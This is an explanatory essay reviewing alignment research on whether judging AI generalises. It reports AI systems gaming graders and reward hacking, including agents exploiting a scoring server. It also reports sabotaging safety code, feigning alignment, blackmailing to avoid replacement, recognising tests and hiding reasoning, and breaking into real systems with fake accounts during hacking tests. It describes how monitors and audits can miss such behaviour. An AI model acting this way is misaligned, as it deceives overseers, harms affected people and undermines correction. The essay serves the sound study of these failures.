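In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if any small group of decisions matters little, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a setting, a policy may behave badly for a while when its situation changes, but retraining corrects it before the damage adds up.

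The formal version has three quantities. ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, assuming the AI behaves well afterwards. k is the delay, measured in decisions, before the AI has learned from its latest data. T is the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned AI of similar ability, below

a constant × ρ × k × √T.

If the constant is 1, a bad decision costs at most $1, and retraining lags by 100 decisions, then the limit on total loss over a million decisions is $100,000, or ten cents per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, it is $1 million, or one cent per decision. The average loss shrinks because the policy makes fewer mistakes as it learns.

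If one of those decisions could destroy a power grid worth $1 billion, ρ rises to $1 billion. The limit for a million decisions becomes $100 trillion, which is far more than there is to lose, so meeting it gives no protection. Retraining after an irreversible mistake can improve only later decisions. The argument would also fail for an AI that could quickly corrupt its own training or take control from people, because its developers could no longer correct it.

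Mathematicians have proved limits of this form for simple kinds of learning, but not for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this. The argument also depends on a perfect objective, one that captures the real value of each decision, including its later effects. It therefore covers unfamiliar situations only when the judging is already good, and it doesn't solve the problems of delayed consequences and misleading evidence.

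A setting can also be unsafe even when each decision in it has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world where every big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI could still do enormous harm there if people couldn't understand the pieces. A milder example is users' growing dependence on a chatbot, which no single conversation reveals.

One commenter on the essay now considers the low-stakes problem mostly solved. That seems premature, because researchers are making little progress on supervising hard, fuzzy tasks. But Christiano's distinction narrows the claim that alignment keeps pace with capability. A judge doesn't have to anticipate every situation when mistakes are minor, visible and reversible.

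### Treating uncertain outcomes as bad

For expensive mistakes, some who expect judgement to carry over well have a different answer, which is to treat an outcome as bad whenever the judge is unsure about it. An AI that does this will stick to familiar options when it finds itself somewhere new. One simple way to build such a judge is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. With invented numbers, it might work like this:

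| Plan | Three judges' scores | Average | Lowest | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| New, and the judges disagree | 10, 9, 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| New, with a flaw that all three miss | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The cautious rule avoids a mistake that averaging would make in choosing between the first two plans. It doesn't help with the third plan, because all the judges are sure. Caution protects against errors only if the judges have some sign that they may be wrong.

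Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested groups of reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Reward models that did about equally well on ordinary data could give very different scores once a policy had trained against them, so their disagreement was informative. Combining them reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models in a group shared some errors. Zhou's unanimous panel had the same weakness.

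A single model can also estimate, to some extent, whether its answers are right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models gave fairly accurate probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The models could partly do this on new kinds of task, but their probabilities were less reliable there. This matters because a cautious judge most needs reliable probabilities on new kinds of task, though newer models may do better.

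Caution also requires a safe alternative. A research assistant that is unsure about an experiment can ask a person and lose an hour. The operator of a failing power grid can't treat every unfamiliar action as bad, because doing nothing may cause a blackout. So caution is a good rule for systems that can stop and ask, provided the judge can detect when a case is beyond its ability to judge.

### Students that surpass their supervisors

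Generalisation can also work in developers' favour. A strong model trained on a weak judge's labels might learn what the judge meant and ignore the judge's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using small language models as stand-ins for human supervisors.

1. They trained a small model on a task with correct labels, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
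2. They trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels.
3. For comparison, they trained the same larger model on correct labels.

The performance gap recovered measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's level towards the level that correct labels would give:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 81%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, the performance gap recovered is 21/30, or 0.7. A student that copied all the supervisor's mistakes would score 0.

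Students usually surpassed their supervisors. The larger model had already learned a lot about language, and the supervisor's errors were often harder to learn than the right answers. Burns and colleagues improved the results by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With this change, a GPT-4 model supervised by a GPT-2-level model recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks.

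Burns and colleagues got much worse results when the student had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. Predicting preferences is a reward model's job, so this counts against the hope that judgement generalises especially well. They also warned that human errors might be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's errors, which is close to Yudkowsky's worry about raters' predictable mistakes.

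The student also faced the same kinds of question in training and testing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can overcome some bad labels, but weaker evidence about how a model behaves in situations unlike any the supervisor labelled.

### When cheating spreads

Rewarding a model on one kind of task can change how it behaves in very different situations. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, showed this in November 2025. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those tricks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. When asked to work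 on a safety-research codebase, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Further training on human feedback fixed only part of the problem. The feedback covered chat-like requests, and the model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. As in the coin problem, a judge who sees only chats gives the same score to a policy that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in chats.

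Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the spread of bad behaviour to other situations, even though the model kept cheating. Apparently, what a model learns about itself from cheating depends on whether it was told that cheating was allowed. This remedy is known as inoculation prompting. Højmark and colleagues describe it as partial, since it can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

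The researchers had supplied the tricks and chosen tasks where the tricks worked, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to this behaviour. The misbehaviour was also easy to recognise. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff, argues that the cases found so far are the easy version of the problem because the models put their bad intentions in their written reasoning. More capable models may hide their intentions better.

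### Learning to please the grader

In the coin game, developers can separate the right goal from the wrong one by moving the coin. They can't use the same remedy on a model that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this tendency reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model behaves identically to an aligned one when the grader rewards what the developers intend, but it scores higher when the grader makes a mistake, so training favours it.

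To measure it, they changed what models believed about their graders. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking that promise.

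They tried this on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

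Someone who saw only the second column of results, where the model believed the grader wanted honesty, would conclude that training had made o3 more honest. The other column suggests that the late version had mostly become better at doing what it thought would score well.

A similar trend appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided more and more with the grader as training went on. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts between users, leadership and European law, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to any authority they had read about. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

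To check their method, the researchers trained other models to please a known authority and used the method to try to identify that authority. This mostly worked, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations.

The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

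### Which traits training spreads

These experiments raise the question of why a trait that nobody set out to reward becomes more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, answer it with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The change in how common the trait is then equals

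the covariance of ω and s.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with the user's guess, and the judge rewards only correct answers. If users often guess right, answers that agree with them will earn more reward on average. A training step that makes those answers 10% more likely raises their share from 40% to 44%. The model now agrees more often, even though the judge rewarded only correctness, and it may keep agreeing when users guess wrong.

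Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small model with half a billion parameters, which answered arithmetic questions accompanied by hints of varying accuracy. The equation closely tracked how much wrong hints swayed the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related calculation that predicts gains in reward from the spread of scores before training. Across 318 training runs, the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79.

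Developers could use such methods to catch a bad trait early, but only if someone thinks to measure it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to identify which training pressures make traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model.

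An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose training consists of 1,000 steps spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind is reinforced in ten steps. If each of those steps multiplies its odds by 1.05, they rise by a factor of about 1.6. A strategy that helps with every kind is reinforced in all 1,000 steps, so even if each step multiplies its odds by only 1.01, they rise by a factor of about 21,000. That is enough to make a strategy that began with odds of one to 10,000 more likely than not.

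This is awkward for developers, because varied training is also the standard remedy for mistakes like the coin agent's. But understanding what people want and doing it also works on most tasks, and this strategy may be much more common in the model to begin with than reward-seeking. The theory predicts that general strategies will win. Which one wins depends on which ones the model starts with and how often the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend.

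Good traits can also spread, as Jagadeesh and colleagues found when they rewarded truthfulness and openness to correction. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters. They got much weaker results on other models, perhaps because their training data wasn't good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

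### Models that recognise tests

Developers usually look for bad generalisation by testing a model in new situations before release. These tests give misleading results if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises four out of five tests, it will misbehave in only 2% of them overall.

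Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem. When they told models in the prompt what the grader and the users each wanted, some models treated the conflict between the two as a trap. One decided to side with the users because it thought the graders would reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the users wanted. The researchers chose these examples, so they don't show how common such reasoning is. But they help explain why the group changed the models' beliefs through training instead.

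Written reasoning doesn't reveal every case of a model thinking about its grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, this unwritten reasoning increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation was affecting its behaviour.

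A model that thinks about a grader doesn't necessarily have bad intentions, and one that recognises a test may behave the same way outside it. To check whether it does, developers can review randomly chosen real conversations after they end, as Leike's proposal allows, so that the model has no artificial scenario to recognise. But it may still know that reviews happen, and a model waiting for a rare chance to do irreversible harm could pass every review until that chance came.

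## Judging whether models are aligned and whether alignment research is sound

Developers have to decide whether a model is safe to release even though a dangerous one might pass every review. AI already does much of the work behind that decision, such as running tests and reading transcripts. Leike wants AI to also work out how to align the next generation of AI.

Supporters and critics of the evaluation advantage both treat alignment research as the decisive case. If people can tell good alignment research from bad, AI progress will speed it up along with capability research. Otherwise, AI will speed up capability research while producing alignment research that only looks sound. Mistakes can also build up, because research done by one generation of models determines how developers train and test the next.

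### Auditing models with other models

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes automated auditing, which he considers the best measure of alignment so far, though a very imperfect one:

1. An auditing model receives a scenario to investigate, such as a target model that faces shutdown unless it harms people.
2. The auditor plays out the scenario and tries to get the target model to misbehave.
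3. A third model reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

As with a bug report, anyone can confirm the problem in a bad transcript, but a clean audit is weaker evidence.

By this measure, models improved a lot in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and November's Opus 4.5 was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Earlier in the year, Leike had been nervous because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were lying and cheating on tests, and most of them would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Anthropic then added some training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, which almost disappeared in its tests from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

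The models might simply have learned to recognise audits. Anthropic used the models' internal activity to estimate how much this affected their behaviour, and found a dataset that made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. After Anthropic removed it, the final model was less aware of tests and behaved better. If good behaviour had come mainly from recognising tests, less awareness should have made the behaviour worse. This is decent evidence of real improvement, although Leike claims this only for Anthropic's models.

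Progress like this has reassured some researchers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who helped develop the theory of catastrophic Goodhart, quit his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Leike is more cautious and says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce.

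In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly to match the rising stakes. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often as the last one but can do ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times higher. The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate Barak's intuitions and don't plot data.

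Barak thinks alignment is still improving even though models have passed the point where people can reliably supervise them. He credits the improvement to models showing little scheming or collusion, which lets developers use them to monitor one another. This supports the hope that AI help can keep judges ahead of the models they judge, but the approach depends on the monitors being honest. Barak expects that if models began to scheme, developers would struggle even to measure their alignment.

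### Tests that affected real people

Some of the most worrying behaviour in 2026 came to light by accident. The UK AI Security Institute had left internet access on during a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

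Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute, which both investigated the behaviour, disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised that they were being tested. Leike's evidence from Opus 4.5 suggests that recognising tests had little effect in 2025, but this may have changed.

Anthropic has also had trouble finding incidents in its own records. In four other cases, Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of these cases. An AI agent that helped select the transcripts had missed a set from tests with internet access, which contained the fourth. Anthropic discovered the missing set only while preparing transcripts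 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Once someone had the right transcripts, the break-ins were easy to recognise, as we would expect if judging outcomes is easier than producing them. Finding those transcripts was much harder.

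### Outside reviews of a developer's safety case

Developers also have to combine such evidence into an overall judgement. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic does this by arguing that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave in some situations. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

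Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Risk can rise even though audit scores improved, because it also depends on how much harm a model could do.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That protection will weaken as models improve. The reviewers considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its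 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is strong evidence that alignment had not visibly kept pace with capability. However, the review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, although it removed nothing.

METR had similar reservations about Anthropic's case that its models wouldn't cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report didn't adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from models available in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So reviewers can find weaknesses in a safety case without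 being able to show that the model is dangerous.

Other people often can't check the reviewers' work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. She says the field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

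### Nine AI researchers with one score to raise

AI agents can make rapid progress on an alignment problem when a number measures success. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) showed this with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model using only a much weaker model's labels, and they were scored on the performance gap recovered. They worked mainly on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues had usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this kind of task.

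Each agent could write code, train models, share findings with the others, and submit predictions to a server that returned a score. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods and had reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents because they worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in about 110. The agents could also invent new methods and check their scores without limit. Even so, their research got results at a low cost of $22 an hour.

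One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, assumes that a label is more trustworthy if it fits what the strong model has already learned. For each training example, the method checks whether the weak model gave the same label to other examples that the strong model represents similarly. It combines this with a few similar checks, keeps the half of the examples that score best, and trains the strong model on those. Wen and colleagues describe the method as alien, but people can still follow it. The researchers say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. This is direct evidence that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, at least in terms of effort.

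The agents also cheated. Some used patterns in the data to find answers without any help from the weak model. Others kept whichever random runs scored well, or used the scoring server to work out hidden labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. In mathematics and coding, some methods that relied on shortcuts also did well on test questions from a different source, so a good result on unfamiliar questions did not rule out cheating.

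The researchers detected and disqualified the cheating entries, but the legitimate methods didn't always work in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code, though the code score was still about double the human baseline. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. One of the top methods improved Claude Sonnet 4's results by half a percentage point when tested on Anthropic's production system, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they hadn't drawn out enough of what the model knew, and they tested only one idea, so this is weak evidence that such methods fail on larger models.

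Wen and colleagues call problems like this "outcome-gradable". Their experiment shows that AI can make progress on such a problem once people have built a good measure of success, and that people have to watch closely for cheating. It provides little evidence about whether people can recognise good research without such a measure, because the server did most of the evaluation.

Choosing the measure of success may be the harder part. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 could solve some programming tasks that every public model METR had previously tested could not solve. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

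Most tests of AI research don't cover this skill well. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that most of the representative benchmarks they classified check whether a system completes a defined task correctly, and that none yet measures whether it has made a real scientific contribution. They also cite a benchmark on which the novelty of AI-proposed methods was almost uncorrelated with how well the methods worked (−0.06). Choosing the proposals that looked most original would therefore have been no better than chance at picking effective ones.

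### Repairing ten kinds of misbehaviour

A follow-up experiment applied automated research to misbehaviour itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, studied ten problems in August 2026, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each problem, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to retrain a small model, and between three and five benchmarks measured their success. On each benchmark, the share of the gap that a method closed was

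(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90%, 80% and 50% of the gap on three benchmarks would score about 71%, but one that closed 90%, 80% and 0% would score zero. This scoring discouraged methods that worked on only some of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

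The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases, the retrained models did better in automated audits too. When the agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, so it was important to use several measures.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's summary of the study highlights deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But this compares the average result of the agents' best methods with the average of all the human proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

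The human researchers also couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the top method would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result still shows that trial and error can beat untested expert ideas when a benchmark scores the trials.

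A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and none of those 39 became a reported method. Most of them resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and models tend to be worse at spotting errors in work that resembles their own. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

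Chen and colleagues also tried a small version of Leike's plan, in which one model helps to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the released version closed 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the model it was aligning, and it had been optimising its score on the same audit that measured the final result.

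These successes are again limited to failures that someone already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise against if a failure is so new or rare that no benchmark exists. They also expect alignment research to slow when failures appear only during long tasks. In their experiment, each method trained for about 30 minutes, so 150 attempts took about 75 hours of training. If each attempt needed two days, the same number would take 300 days on one machine. Running many machines in parallel would help, but capability research could still move faster.

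### Errors that reviewers don't catch

Someone has to combine the research and estimate how likely it is that the next model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. The research could contain errors that neither people nor AIs notice, and developers would then release a dangerous model while believing they had good evidence that it was safe.

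Training on reviewers' approval makes this more likely. Suppose a batch of AI-written research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and training then makes each kind rarer in proportion to how often reviewers catch it:

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious errors | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 45 |
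| Errors that reviewers catch | 50 | 9 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 50 | 41 |

The reviewers now find 82% fewer errors, which makes the research look far better, but the number they miss has fallen by only 18%. Readers may therefore trust the research much more than its improvement justifies.

AI systems that do alignment research may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Later, AI-written research may rely on concepts that people can't understand.

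Even flawless papers can mislead if readers treat them as independent when they share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next model isn't scheming but rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper reports one test, which an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time.

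If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a scheming model would then pass every test, the chance after ten passes is about 2.5%, roughly 100 times as high. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change that figure.

Methods such as debate don't yet solve this problem. They rely on the answers to smaller questions being easy to combine, as they are in a proof. But in a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities that depend on one another in ways nobody fully understands.

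Human researchers share mistaken assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects such errors eventually, but they don't think alignment researchers can safely wait for that. AI could make the problem worse, because thousands of copies of one model may share a blind spot. Using models from several companies would help, although Zhou's experiments suggest that even different models make many of the same errors.

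The argument explains how a safety assessment could fail but not how often it would. To find out, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents real research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ends. Researchers would already know how each project turned out, so they could check both the agents' conclusions and the reviewers' verdicts on them.

### Which research people can check

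Alignment research varies a lot in how easy it is to judge. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about automating work that people can check through experiments or formal methods. For example, researchers can test a new way to detect deception on models they have trained to deceive. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as arguments about which dangers to expect from superintelligence. People can evaluate such research mainly by thinking and arguing about it, and philosophy and political debate suggest that they aren't very good at that.

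Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve people's judgement of the rest. For example, researchers could insert errors into philosophical arguments and measure how many of the errors AI-assisted judges find. This would be useful, but the errors people think to insert may be easier to find than the ones Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

The two kinds of research are also hard to separate. One commenter on the essay argued that ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual work. The commenter had found very different published figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemicals, and a scientist has to interpret such figures before learning anything from them. In the experiments on automated alignment, people similarly had to decide first that the benchmarks measured something important.

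In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith agreed that capability research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. He therefore thinks restraint in building more capable systems is extremely important, even if automated alignment research works.

Leike replies in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers have already made many parts of the field measurable. For example, they can score work on supervising stronger models by how much of the performance gap it recovers, and work on production models by automated audits. Where no measure exists, he suggests writing detailed criteria and refining them until they are hard to cheat. If AI researchers lack a sense of which ideas are promising, they can try many, keep the most interesting results and repeat those experiments several times.

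The April and August experiments support him on the value of trying many ideas. Repeating an experiment protects against lucky results, but it doesn't help if the experiment measures the wrong thing. A commenter on Leike's essay added that researchers make judgement calls throughout the research process. An AI that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and nobody has time to check all of those decisions.

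Leike's stronger reply relies on his plan for a roughly human-level AI researcher working in a field its judges know well. Its arguments should be no harder to follow than a colleague's, which makes the worry about incomprehensible research less pressing at this stage. But experts often disagree about their colleagues' work, as the split decisions at NeurIPS show, and an AI researcher would produce far more work than a colleague does. Spending an hour on each of the 1,601 methods in the August study would take one person about 40 working weeks. In practice, people would have to let AI choose most of what they read.

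Barak doesn't think current alignment is good enough for AI to take over the problem. He expects progress to require many rounds of experiments, with AI as an assistant. He argues that developers can't wait for AI to solve alignment, because they will keep using AI for riskier work in the meantime. Leike warns that there may be little time to work out how to align a superintelligence once AI does most of the research on its own successors.
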